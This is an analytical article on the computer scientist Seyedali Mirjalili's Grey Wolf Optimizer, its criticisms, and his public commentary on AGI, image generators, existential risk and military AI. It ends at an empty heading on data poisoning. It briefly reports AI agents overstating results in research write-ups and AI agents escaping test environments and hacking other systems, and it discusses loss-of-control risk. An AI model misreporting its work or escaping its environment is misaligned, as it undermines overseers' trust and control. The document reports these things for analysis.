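# Seyedali Mirjalili's public commentary on AI progress, AGI and risks

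## Mirjalili's research and his turn to public commentary

Seyedali Mirjalili, who often goes by Ali, is a professor of artificial intelligence at Torrens University Australia. Other researchers know him mainly for optimisation algorithms named after animals, especially the Grey Wolf Optimizer of 2014. Since 2023 he has also explained and assessed AI for general readers, mostly in The Conversation, a website where academics write about their subjects. His articles there cover human-level AI, image generators' mistakes, existential risk, tampering with training data, open models, energy use and AI-controlled traffic lights.

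Mirjalili comes from Iran. GLA University in India, where he is an adjunct professor, lists a computer engineering degree from Yazd (2008), a master's from Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (2011) and a PhD from Griffith University in Brisbane (2016). His master's thesis combined two existing search methods, particle swarm optimisation and the gravitational search algorithm, to train a simple kind of neural network. By his own account, he founded Torrens University's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and Optimisation in 2019. His 2024 author profile at The Conversation listed over 500 published works and 80,000 citations. By November 2026, his research profile at Torrens listed over 800 works and 160,000 citations.

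Most of that work concerns metaheuristics, which are general search procedures that look for good solutions to an optimisation problem without guaranteeing the best one. In a podcast, transcribed in Torrens University's *Research that Matters Transcript*, he explained the idea with ants. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail back to the nest, other ants follow and reinforce it, and the colony ends up on a short path. With trucks in place of ants and customers in place of food, the same principle can plan deliveries between 20 Australian cities, a problem with far too many possible routes to check one by one. He compared his job to designing an engine that other people put into cars.

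He was already teaching the public at that point, with about 4,000 YouTube subscribers and 12,000 students in online courses. Press work followed in 2023. Mirjalili's media page lists an ABC News interview about the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, as well as smaller items such as a comment on Uber's surge pricing during a Sydney train failure.

### The articles in The Conversation

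Torrens University lists his pieces newest first and without dates. In date order they are:

- April 2023: *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence? We asked five experts*
- July 2023: *If AI image generators are so smart, why do they struggle*, on garbled lettering and wrong numbers of objects in AI pictures
- July 2024: *Meta just launched the largest 'open' AI model in history. Here's why it matters*
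- 2025: *From climate change to landfill*, on AI as a remedy for environmental problems, and the catch in it
- October 2025: *Does AI pose an existential risk? We asked 5 experts*
- October 2025: *What is AI poisoning? A computer scientist explains*
- June 2026: *Your AI habit is wasting precious resources. Here's how to use it responsibly*
- July 2026: *New trial of AI-powered traffic lights*, on which road users get to go first

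That is a small body of work for someone with 800 academic publications, and he is one of five contributors to each of the two "we asked" pieces.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions and carry out tasks, as they do with ChatGPT. Training data are the examples from which a model learns, such as text for an LLM or captioned pictures for an image generator. They strongly affect the output. In The Conversation's *If AI image generators are so smart, why do they struggle*, Mirjalili gives the example of a request for four apples, where the model draws on pictures with every number of apples and may return the wrong number.

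Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is vaguer. The introduction to The Conversation's *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?* defines it as the point at which AI "can tackle any intellectual task a human can". Mirjalili was responding to this definition, though other writers use stricter or looser ones.

### How the Grey Wolf Optimizer works

Mirjalili made his name with an algorithm unrelated to language. *Grey Wolf Optimizer* (Mirjalili, Mirjalili and Lewis, 2014) describes a way to find the lowest value of a function without knowing its slope. The user only needs to be able to put numbers in and get a score out, so the method suits engineering problems where the score comes from a simulation and nobody can write down a derivative.

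Each candidate solution is a "wolf", which in practice is a list of numbers. The search goes like this:

1. Scatter the wolves at random and score each one.
2. Pick out the three with the best scores. These are the leaders (alpha, beta and delta), and they guide the rest.
3. For a wolf at position X and a leader at position Xp, compute a distance D = |C·Xp − X| and then a trial point X' = Xp − A·D. Do this for all three leaders.
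4. Move the wolf to the mean of its three trial points.
5. Score the wolves again and repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The randomness comes from A = 2a·r1 − a and C = 2·r2, where r1 and r2 are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. So C lies anywhere from 0 to 2, and A anywhere from −a to a. The quantity a falls linearly from 2 at the start to 0 at the end. A trial point lies at a distance of |A|·D from its leader. Early on, |A| can be greater than 1, which sends wolves outwards to explore. Once a drops below 1, halfway through, |A| can no longer exceed 1 and the pack closes in. C stays fully random to the end, which is meant to help the pack escape a spot that is only locally good.

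For example, one step of the algorithm can be worked by hand for f(x) = x², whose lowest point is at 0. The leaders are at 1, 2 and 3, the wolf is at 5, and A = 0.5 and C = 1 for all three leaders. The wolf's distances from the leaders are 4, 3 and 2, so the trial points are 1 − 2 = −1, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 3 − 1 = 2. Their mean is 0.5, so the wolf moves from 5 to 0.5 and its score drops from 25 to 0.25. This is lower than all three leaders' scores, so the wolf will be the alpha in the next round.

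Mirjalili and colleagues compared the method with particle swarm optimisation and several other established methods on 29 standard test functions, running it 30 times on each, and reported very competitive results. They also applied it to the design of a spring, a welded beam and a pressure vessel, and to a problem in optics. The algorithm is short and has few settings to tune, which probably contributed as much to its popularity as the test results.

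### Is it new?

In *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) compared the components of six popular animal-themed methods, four of them Mirjalili's, with those of older methods. They concluded that only the vocabulary was new. Dorigo invented ant colony optimisation, the method behind Mirjalili's truck example, so the complaint is not about animal inspiration itself.

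Their case against the Grey Wolf Optimizer rests on its similarity to particle swarm optimisation, which dates from 1995. In that method, each candidate solution (a "particle") moves toward the best point it has found and the best point its neighbours have found. A 2011 version computes three points for every particle, takes their centre, and draws a random point from a sphere around that centre. The Grey Wolf Optimizer also computes three points and takes their centre, but every wolf uses the same three leaders instead of its own history, and the centre itself becomes the new position.

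Camacho-Villalón and colleagues also compared the algorithm with how wolves hunt. The 2014 paper divides a hunt into seven activities, and the algorithm models two of them. The first version of the formulas, without A, tended to get stuck. Adding A fixed this, but it also meant adding an episode to the wolf story in which the pack leaves to look for better prey.

The critics' heading "The grey wolf optimizer is PSO" is a bit strong. No earlier version of particle swarm has exactly the same formulas, and the critics list the differences themselves. But their argument only requires the two methods to be closely related. If the wolf metaphor adds nothing to how the method works, readers have to strip it away before they can see what the method does, which is a real burden in a field with dozens of such papers.

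The 2014 paper cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single search method is best on every problem, as a reason for inventing more methods. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues call this a misreading, and they seem right. Under the theorem, all methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, which gives no reason to expect a new one to do better on the problems people actually have.

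The complaint is widespread. Campelo, Aranha and colleagues (2021) published an open letter about metaphor-based methods that appear without clear motivation "beyond the desire of their authors to publish their papers". According to *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024), two journals in the field now strongly discourage such submissions.

### The pull towards zero

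A more damaging criticism is about whether the Grey Wolf algorithm works as claimed. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *The defect of the Grey Wolf optimization algorithm and its verification method*, found that it performs well when the best solution is at 0, and worse the farther the best solution is from 0. This distance should not affect a search method's performance, because the choice of origin is arbitrary.

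The trouble is visible in the formula D = |C·Xp − X|, because C multiplies the leader's position, which is measured from zero. We can return to the example with C = 1.5 and shift the whole problem by 10, which changes only the labels on the axis. The function is then (x − 10)², with the leaders at 11, 12 and 13 and the wolf at 15.

| Leader | D with the optimum at 0 | D with the optimum at 10 |
|---|---|---|
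| First | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With A = 0.5 as before, the wolf lands 1 unit from the optimum in the original problem and happens to land closer, at 0.5 units, in the shifted one. Over many steps, though, the wolf in the original problem does better. If a wolf is already exactly on a leader at position p, then D = |C − 1|·|p|. When p is 0, D is 0 and the wolf stays put. When p is 100, D can be anything up to 100 and the wolf moves away again, with only the slow decline of a to reduce these moves. So the pack can settle more precisely on zero than on other points.

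The 2014 results fit this fairly well. Mirjalili and colleagues report that their grey wolf optimizer beat every rival on three of the seven tests that have a single valley, and all three have their lowest point at the origin. The first test adds up the squares of 30 numbers, and the optimizer's average score was 6.59 × 10⁻²⁸, which is effectively zero. The sixth test shifts the same function off the origin by squaring x + 0.5 instead of x. The optimizer's average there was 0.82, compared with about 0.0001 for particle swarm. *Benchmarking Meta-heuristic Optimization*, a 2020 comparison of several such methods, also found that the grey wolf optimizer converged suspiciously fast because the optimum was at the origin.

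Mirjalili does not appear to have answered either criticism in print. The closest thing to a defence is in the original paper, where the grey wolf algorithm came first on three of six composite tests made from shifted and rotated functions. This is decent evidence that the method can search away from zero, but not that it does so as well as the headline scores suggest.

Other researchers have preferred to repair the algorithm. In *An Enhanced Grey Wolf Optimizer with Elite Inheritance and Balance Search Mechanisms*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) praise its simplicity and speed and try to fix two design flaws, neither of which is the pull towards zero. Akbari, Rahimnejad and Gadsden (2021), in *A greedy non-hierarchical grey wolf optimizer for real-world optimization*, removed the hierarchy. In their version, each wolf follows three random pack members and moves only when the move improves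 its score. This version beat the original on 13 of 14 standard tests, most of them shifted. On the shifted version of the simple bowl, the original averaged about 2,030 and the repaired one 0.65.

This fix is slightly awkward because it requires removing the part inspired by wolves. It also leaves C in the formula, so the dependence on zero remains. In *Corrected grey wolf optimizer for continuous optimization*, Tsai addresses the cause by deleting both C and the absolute value.

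The defect may matter less in practice than on the test functions. Akbari and colleagues also tried both versions on a real engineering task, dividing electricity demand among generators at the lowest cost. In all three power systems they tried, the original algorithm's average cost was within half a percent of the repaired one's, so an engineer who used it probably got a usable answer. But the defect does undermine the claim that the algorithm outperforms older methods, which was the reason to switch to it.

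### "Number one AI researcher"

Torrens University's staff page describes Mirjalili as the "number-one AI researcher" on Stanford University's list of top scientists since 2023. The university's *Seyedali Mirjalili is recognised as the world's best AI expert* reports that The Australian's research magazine also named him the world's top AI researcher, and attributes this to his citation record.

The Stanford list is a citation database. *Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas, 2020) explains how it works. Ioannidis is at Stanford, and Baas is at Elsevier, the publisher whose index, Scopus, supplies the data. The database scores each scientist on six numbers: total citations, two versions of the h-index (the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each), and citations to papers on which the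 person was sole author, sole or first author, and sole, first or last author. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these numbers, each divided by the highest such logarithm in the database, and is calculated without anyone reading the papers.

The ranking has two tables, one covering a whole career and one covering citations received in a single year. Mirjalili's "number one" ranking comes from the single-year table. Torrens University reported that in the 2023 edition he came first in AI and fifth across all of science for citations received in 2022. Over the whole period from 1996 to 2022, he came 17th in AI.

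"AI" is also shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence & Image Processing", one of the 174 subfields into which the list sorts scientists according to where most of their papers fall. Top Researchers List, a site that republishes the data, puts 458,615 authors in this subfield. Someone who designs swarm algorithms is ranked against someone who builds language models, although they may never read each other's work.

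The compilers are more open about the list's limits than the universities that use it. They warn on their *Frequently Asked Questions* page that "some of the listed scientists may not be excellent", and say that they endorse no particular use of the data. Citation counts also include citations from critics. In June 2022 Camacho-Villalón and colleagues found over 18,000 citations on Google Scholar to the four Mirjalili papers they were criticizing. Their own article added to that total, as does every paper that fixes flaws in the Grey Wolf Optimizer.

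The ranking is good evidence that a great many researchers build on his optimisation work, but very weak evidence of expertise in LLMs. The 2014 paper recommends metaheuristics because they need no derivatives, whereas developers train LLMs by computing derivatives for billions of parameters at once. The ranking is no evidence of expertise in AI risk, because hardly any of those citations concern the subject.

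Mirjalili's work also covers current AI. His Torrens research profile includes co-authored 2026 papers on using an LLM to detect toxic language in online games and on agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). He has also worked on the machine-learning models behind Amica, a service for separating couples. But the profile's list of research interests, which starts with evolutionary computation and ends with feature selection, includes neither language models nor AI risk. He writes about those subjects as a computer scientist from a neighbouring specialty, so his articles on them should be judged by their arguments.

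## Human-level AI and the limits of current models

Mirjalili's first article in The Conversation also contains his boldest claim. In April 2023 the editors asked five researchers whether AI would ever reach human-level intelligence, and all five said yes. His answer, which ScienceAlert republished along with the other four, is only a few short paragraphs long. Its steps are:

1. Many people believed that only humans could play computer games, recognise images or create content, and technology proved them wrong.
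2. Better algorithms, together with plentiful data and computing power, have brought a level of automation that people could not previously imagine.
3. On the same trajectory, more general AI is "a certainty of the future".
4. AI has not yet advanced much in tasks that need intuition, empathy or creativity, but breakthroughs in algorithms will change this.
5. Once AI has human-like abilities there will be a "snowball effect", in which AI systems improve themselves with little or no human involvement.

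He also calls AGI a significant challenge with ethical and social implications. But he doesn't say what could stop it.

### Do past successes make AGI certain?

The first step works well against sceptics who pick a task, declare it uniquely human and conclude that machines will never do it. Such people have a poor record. But Mirjalili's list contains only tasks that machines had already learned to do. Listing tasks they hadn't learned would have been just as easy in 2023, and he starts such a list in step 4.

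Most of these successes also came from separate systems. A program that plays Go can't label a photograph, so a series of such successes is fairly weak evidence that one system will eventually do everything. LLMs weaken this objection a lot, because a single model can write essays, code and exam answers. Mirjalili could have based his case on LLMs, but he uses the older examples.

It is also unclear where he draws the line between "content creation", which AI had mastered, and "creativity", which it had not. Presumably he means producing a competent picture is easier than having an original idea. That is reasonable, but without a test for originality, nobody can tell when AI has become creative.

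Marcel Scharth, a machine-learning researcher on the same panel, had a better argument for the same conclusion. Human brains show that the laws of physics allow flexible intelligence, and he sees no fundamental reason why a machine couldn't perform the necessary computations. His argument doesn't depend on a track record, and he claims only that human-level AI is possible, not that it is certain. Christina Maher, who works on computational neuroscience, argued that humans learn critical reasoning and an understanding of emotion over many years of childhood, and that if they can learn these things, AI probably can too. That level of confidence seems about right given the evidence any of them had.

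### What "the same trajectory" assumes

Step 3 holds only if data and computing power keep growing and keep producing more general ability. Step 4 adds new algorithms, which are harder to extrapolate. Scharth also thought that AGI would need breakthroughs, but he called them unpredictable and the timeline highly uncertain. The two men agree on nearly everything that matters here, and Scharth's conclusion follows better from those shared views.

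Brodsky's IBM article *Beyond big models* reports a survey in which most AI researchers thought that deep learning (training large neural networks) would not lead to AGI by itself.

Mirjalili is the last of 19 authors on a 2025 survey of AGI research that supports a version of this view. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) states that scaling alone "cannot achieve AGI". Developers train LLMs to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The survey argues that this teaches a model the surface patterns of language but gives it no grounding in the physical world, no lasting memory and no goals. It adds that further training on instructions and human feedback makes the model more useful but doesn't change its architecture. The survey therefore argues that AGI needs a different design, with separate modules for abilities such as spatial and social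 intelligence.

This contradicts his 2023 answer if "the same trajectory" meant more data and bigger computers, but is consistent with it if the phrase included new algorithms. The second reading is more charitable and, given step 4, probably correct, although it makes "certainty" even harder to defend.

The paper's weak point is its treatment of reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem in many steps before answering. Qureshi and colleagues credit these models with mathematical and logical abilities far beyond those of the largest ordinary LLMs, and describe them as a shift away from the older kind. But a reasoning model still produces one token after another, and developers mostly make one by training an existing LLM further. So one of the paper's main examples of progress came from an approach that Qureshi and colleagues say can't lead to AGI. That approach may still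 fall short of AGI, but their claim that the limits lie in the architecture looks too strong.

One section of a paper with 19 authors is about as close as Mirjalili has come to a published opinion on reasoning models, and it is weak evidence of what he personally thinks. None of the media pieces on Torrens University Australia's list is about reasoning models or whether any particular new model is AGI. It is therefore safer not to attribute a view to him on either question.

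Aaron Snoswell and Niusha Shafiabady, two other Australian academics who answered The Conversation's October 2025 question about existential risk, were blunter than Mirjalili about where AI was going, but they disagreed with each other. Snoswell called the gains in generative AI "incremental and unsustainable". Shafiabady thought that AI was still narrow but that the leading models were rapidly gaining general abilities. A year later, Shafiabady's description has proved much more accurate.

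### A forecast without a date

Mirjalili writes that AGI is "just a matter of time". This forecast is not very informative, because no event in any particular year could prove it wrong.

Scharth made a riskier forecast. The median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was then 2032, which he found too optimistic. He thought 2059 was plausible, the year by which experts in a 2022 survey had put the chance of human-level AI at 50%. This appears to be the survey of 356 experts by Katja Grace and colleagues that the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) describes. Maher said only that human-level AI would perhaps not come soon. Dana Rezazadegan, an AI and data science lecturer, expected advances in quantum computing to determine how smart AI gets, but AI has since improved enormously on ordinary chips. Mirjalili's answer was too vague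 to be contradicted in this way.

Whether the forecast has already come true depends on the definition. The Conversation's editors asked about AI that can tackle any intellectual task a human can. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that researchers at its San Diego campus reject this standard as too demanding, since no individual human can do every task either. They propose increasingly hard tiers of evidence, starting with basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next tier, expert, includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. A superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, but the researchers don't think general intelligence has to be superhuman, and they argue that current models already qualify as AGI.

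If they are right, Mirjalili's prediction came true within a few years, and 2059 was decades too late. By the editors' definition, the question is still open, though 2032 no longer looks especially optimistic. Either way, Mirjalili deserves some credit for the direction of his forecast, but none for its timing.

### Why image generators couldn't write or count

In July 2023, three months after the AGI article, Mirjalili explained in The Conversation why programs such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 could produce a convincing landscape but often garbled a shop sign or drew a hand with six fingers. He began with how these programs learn. A neural network sees a huge number of images and associates combinations of shapes with things. For example, two lines that lean towards each other might be the tip of a pencil or the roof of a house.

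A loose association is good enough for roofs, because people rarely mind a slightly odd slope. Letters are also just lines and shapes to the model, but a small error can turn one letter into another or into nonsense, which readers notice at once. The model also needs far more examples to get letters right, because they appear in so many fonts and arrangements. Mirjalili names insufficient training data as the main cause of these errors.

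Hands are difficult for several of these reasons. In photographs they are often small, half hidden or wrapped around an object, so the training pictures often don't show all five fingers. The model makes similar mistakes when counting, as with the four apples, because it has no clear concept of "four" with which to sort its training pictures.

This is a sensible account for general readers. The point about viewers' tolerance is especially good because it explains why the same program could seem both brilliant and incompetent in one picture. The error in the roof may be just as large as the error in the lettering, but viewers tolerate it more.

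Mirjalili called the image generators of 2023 "low-resolution" versions of what was coming and correctly predicted that later ones would be much more accurate. By 2025 the better generators, including the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT that spring, could usually write legible text on a menu or poster and draw a normal hand. They still had trouble with long passages of text and large numbers of objects.

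The diagnosis is harder to assess because Mirjalili combines two explanations for the garbled signs, a shortage of data, which developers can fix, and image generators' having "no true comprehension" of what text symbols mean. Newer programs can spell "bakery" correctly, so either they have acquired some comprehension or the lack of it didn't cause the errors. Mirjalili doesn't choose between the two explanations, but his own forecast fits the first one better.

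The quantity of training data was only part of the problem. Many image generators of the time received the prompt as codes for words or pieces of words, so they had no direct access to spelling and had to learn from pictures alone which letters belonged to which code. More pictures help, but so do a better way of processing the prompt and captions that describe the training pictures accurately.

Paul Formosa, a philosopher on the April panel, had avoided the question of comprehension by defining intelligence as what a system can do, such as learn, reason or use tools, and setting consciousness aside. On this view, a program that reliably draws four apples when asked for four understands "four" as well as the task requires. Someone who means more than this by "true comprehension" needs to name a task that would reveal the difference, and Mirjalili names only spelling and counting in his article.

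Difficulty with quantities lasted longer in a related task, reading pictures instead of making them. Qureshi and colleagues showed four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, a picture of a Christmas tree in a room 257 cm high and asked how tall the tree was. The tree was 190 cm tall, and all four models got it wrong, although the prompt told them to reason step by step. This is a single picture, and many people would also misjudge it, so the result illustrates a weakness but doesn't show how large it is.

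### AI that improves AI

In Mirjalili's 2023 answer, AI first reaches human-like ability and then takes over its own development. That last step, snowballing self-improvement, has become the easiest to check. Rezazadegan and Scharth also expected AI to improve itself.

The speed-up seems to have started before that, while people were still in charge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working inside the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

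Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on an index of benchmark scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

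That last number matters most for Mirjalili's claim, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A single comparison showing that development speed has doubled doesn't show whether the gain is a one-off or the start of a snowball, in which each generation of models speeds up the next. Suppose that a new generation used to take 12 months to build. If AI help halves this once, every later generation takes 6 months. In a snowball, the times run 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 24 months however many generations there are. It is also possible that development doesn't speed up at all. If each generation does research twice as fast but the next improvement takes twice as much work to find, the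 time stays at 12 months.

AI research is not yet done with what Mirjalili called "minimal to no human involvement". The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published in November 2026 describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the fully automated process.

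The companies report less human input. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that full self-improvement had not been achieved, but that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because counting decisions gives the choice of a research programme the same weight as a choice of settings. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that Sol could design its own successor.

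Tests of original research have gone worse for AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their test was not clean because they had already seen the method.

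CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, got a similar result when it let researchers grade AI agents' attempts at the researchers' own questions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the researchers rejected the agents' papers.

These tests are small, and Owen and Bye used only one human method as their yardstick, so a model could fail to match it yet find something else of value. Still, the results fit with METR's better than they first appear to. AI is speeding up work for which someone can specify a score, but it has more trouble deciding what is worth trying. Mirjalili's Grey Wolf Optimizer has a similar limit, since a person must supply the function before it can search. The snowball he describes requires AI to take over that part as well.

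## Existential risk, military AI and poisoned training data

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on "giant AI experiments". More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Judging by the summaries under *TV and Radio Interviews* on his website, Seyedali Mirjalili shared the letter's concerns but thought that stopping AI development was not feasible. He wanted governments to write rules for responsible use instead, and he saw a growing need for "counter AI systems" that can tell AI-generated content from real content. He also hoped that AI would help with climate change and poverty.

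No pause followed. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had sped up their adoption of AI. This fits Mirjalili's prediction, but doesn't quite prove that a pause was infeasible, since no government tried to impose one. His alternative also overlapped with the letter, which had called for better regulation alongside the pause, and by September the institute was campaigning for regulation too.

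Around the same time, The Australian described him as confident that robots "won't take our jobs or kill us". The headline compared the future of AI to R2-D2, the helpful robot in Star Wars, rather than the Terminator. His website gives no date for the article, but it mentions his award from the newspaper's Research 2023 magazine. Torrens University announced that award with a partial citation count for 2022, so the article may date from late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out.

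### The militarisation argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse of civilisation. In October 2025 The Conversation asked five Australian researchers whether AI poses one, and published their answers in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Its introduction cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. Three of the five researchers said no. Mirjalili said yes, but is more worried that people will use AI to destroy civilisation than that AI will take over by itself. He considers "militarisation and pervasive surveillance" the clearest path to disaster.

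His whole answer is under 200 words long, and the military argument takes up two sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Putting AI into weapons reduces human control over them.
2. It also leads to an arms race.
3. If governments mismanage the race, it could end in an AI-driven world war.
4. Such a war could end civilisation for good.

He doesn't state the last step, but without it he has described a terrible war and not an existential risk.

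If an enemy's AI system reacts in seconds, waiting for a person to decide can lose the battle, so armies have a reason to remove the person or reduce the decision to pressing "approve". AI doesn't have to reduce human control over a weapon, though. A person can still approve every strike, and a more accurate weapon may follow its commander's intentions more closely. Human judgement mattered in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to assess a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm. That example isn't conclusive, because a better warning system might not have raised the alarm at all.

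The arms race is the most plausible step. Limits on AI weapons would be harder to verify than the missile limits that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a drone's software waits for a human decision. If two rivals both keep people in charge of firing, each would gain speed by removing them, and each knows that the other could do so with a software update. Mirjalili lists loss of control and the arms race as separate effects of AI weapons. His case would be stronger if he had said that each makes the other worse.

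The Cold War's arms race lasted about four decades without leading to a world war. A defender of Mirjalili's argument could reply that nuclear deterrence relies on leaders having time to think and knowing who attacked them, and that fast automated weapons reduce both. Stock markets offer a small precedent. On 6 May 2010, automated traders reacting to one another helped push US share prices down by nearly a tenth before most of the loss reversed, all within about half an hour. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades afterwards, which isn't possible with missiles. Still, Mirjalili's claim depends heavily on the words "if mismanaged", because governments could start a world war by mismanaging almost any military technology.

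The weakest step in the argument is the unstated one, that a world war would end civilisation. Two world wars killed tens of millions of people, and civilisation recovered. A war that ended it would probably involve nuclear or biological weapons, in which case AI would contribute by making their use more likely. This could still be enough for a "yes". If, to use invented numbers, an AI arms race added 5 percentage points to the chance of a world war this century, and one such war in ten would end civilisation permanently, AI would add 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, to the chance of civilisation ending permanently. That's small, but most people would want their government to do something about it.

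Mirjalili doesn't explain how surveillance would pose an existential risk. Other writers suggest that a government able to watch everybody might make itself impossible to remove. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives. Mirjalili may have had something similar in mind, but surveillance wouldn't qualify under the narrower definition of existential risk as extinction or collapse.

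### Why two people who agree with him answered "No"

Snoswell also thinks the danger comes from people, who may make poor choices about how to build and use AI. He answered "No", writing that if existential risks are anywhere, they are in human decisions, not "lurking in the code". Sarah Vivienne Bentley, a research scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also answered "No". She concludes that any threat is "human, not machine", because humans write the code, fund the development and make the rules.

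The disagreement is mostly about what "pose" a risk means. Mirjalili seems to be asking whether civilisation is in more danger with AI than without it, while Snoswell and Bentley are asking who or what would be to blame. People talk about nuclear weapons in Mirjalili's sense, since hardly anyone would say they pose no existential risk just because humans build and fire them. His reading is more useful for anyone deciding what to regulate. If a technology makes human mistakes much more destructive, it is reasonable to restrict it as well as hope for better leaders.

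Snoswell's low opinion of current AI gives him a separate reason for saying no. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, makes a similar argument. He saw little evidence that a superintelligent AI was coming soon, and worried that talk of one would distract people from biased automated decisions, job losses and climate change. Even if they were right about the limits of LLMs, that would be reassuring only about a takeover, because a weapon is also dangerous if its software isn't clever enough to identify targets correctly.

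Shafiabady, who gave the other "Yes", mentions both large-scale misuse and the loss of human control. She cites surveys in which machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of about 5% for extinction-level outcomes this century. She asks for testing before release, independent evaluation and "red lines" that governments can enforce.

### Is takeover really the smaller worry?

There is little evidence that Mirjalili changed his mind between the R2-D2 article and his "Yes". The line about robots is a one-sentence description of a newspaper article, and it is about machines turning on people, which he still ranked second in 2025. He had also agreed with the concerns in the pause letter, which included losing control of civilisation to machines. His tone is clearly darker in 2025, but the two positions are compatible.

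His ranking is harder to reconcile with his 2023 forecast of self-improving AI. Anyone who expects self-improving AI should be quite worried about whether people can still control it. The best defence of his ranking is probably that armies are already adopting AI, while runaway self-improvement is still ahead. That would be a sensible reason to deal with militarisation first, but he doesn't give it, and a later danger isn't necessarily smaller. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported that December. These incidents were nowhere near a takeover, but they make loss of control look less remote than it did when he wrote.

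### Rules for military AI

Mirjalili proposes sorting AI systems by risk and limiting their use in defence, with mandatory human oversight wherever the risk is high. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law of this kind, already sorts AI by risk. It bans some uses and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, including human oversight. But it doesn't apply to AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the uses he fears most. EU lawmakers reasoned that national security is a matter for member states and that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force.

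Extending rules for high-risk AI to military systems would be difficult because the ministry that wants to use a system would usually be the one deciding, in secret, whether it is high-risk. An international treaty would help, but countries had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 and had no binding agreement when Mirjalili wrote.

"Human oversight" also needs a definition. It could mean approving every strike, watching a system and being able to stop it, or reviewing what it did afterwards. Even the strictest version can become a formality, for example if an officer has to approve 480 targets in an eight-hour shift and so has one minute for each.

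The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned both dangers Mirjalili had named. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional a month earlier, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

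The government's side has a respectable argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight. Mirjalili would presumably agree that governments should set the limits, but in this case the government that would have to do so was also the customer that had refused them.

This makes his dismissal of the pause look a bit odd. He called a six-month pause infeasible, though it needed the cooperation of only a handful of companies. In 2025 he asked for "globally enforced guardrails" to keep AI away from bad actors. These need the cooperation of rival armies and would also have to cover models that anyone can download. He could reply that guardrails are easier to accept because they let everybody keep building. That seems right for most civilian AI, but a military that accepts a limit may end up with a slower weapon than its enemy's.

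He also recommends aligning AI's objectives with human values, keeping humans in control and testing systems "at every step". These are good ideas, but alignment does little about his main fear, because a weapon that does exactly what its commander wants can still start a war. Alignment mainly addresses the takeover he ranks second, so he evidently doesn't dismiss that risk.

His list also includes the need for AI systems to represent the world accurately, without bias or an agenda. Later that month, he explained how someone could deliberately prevent this.

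### Poisoned training data

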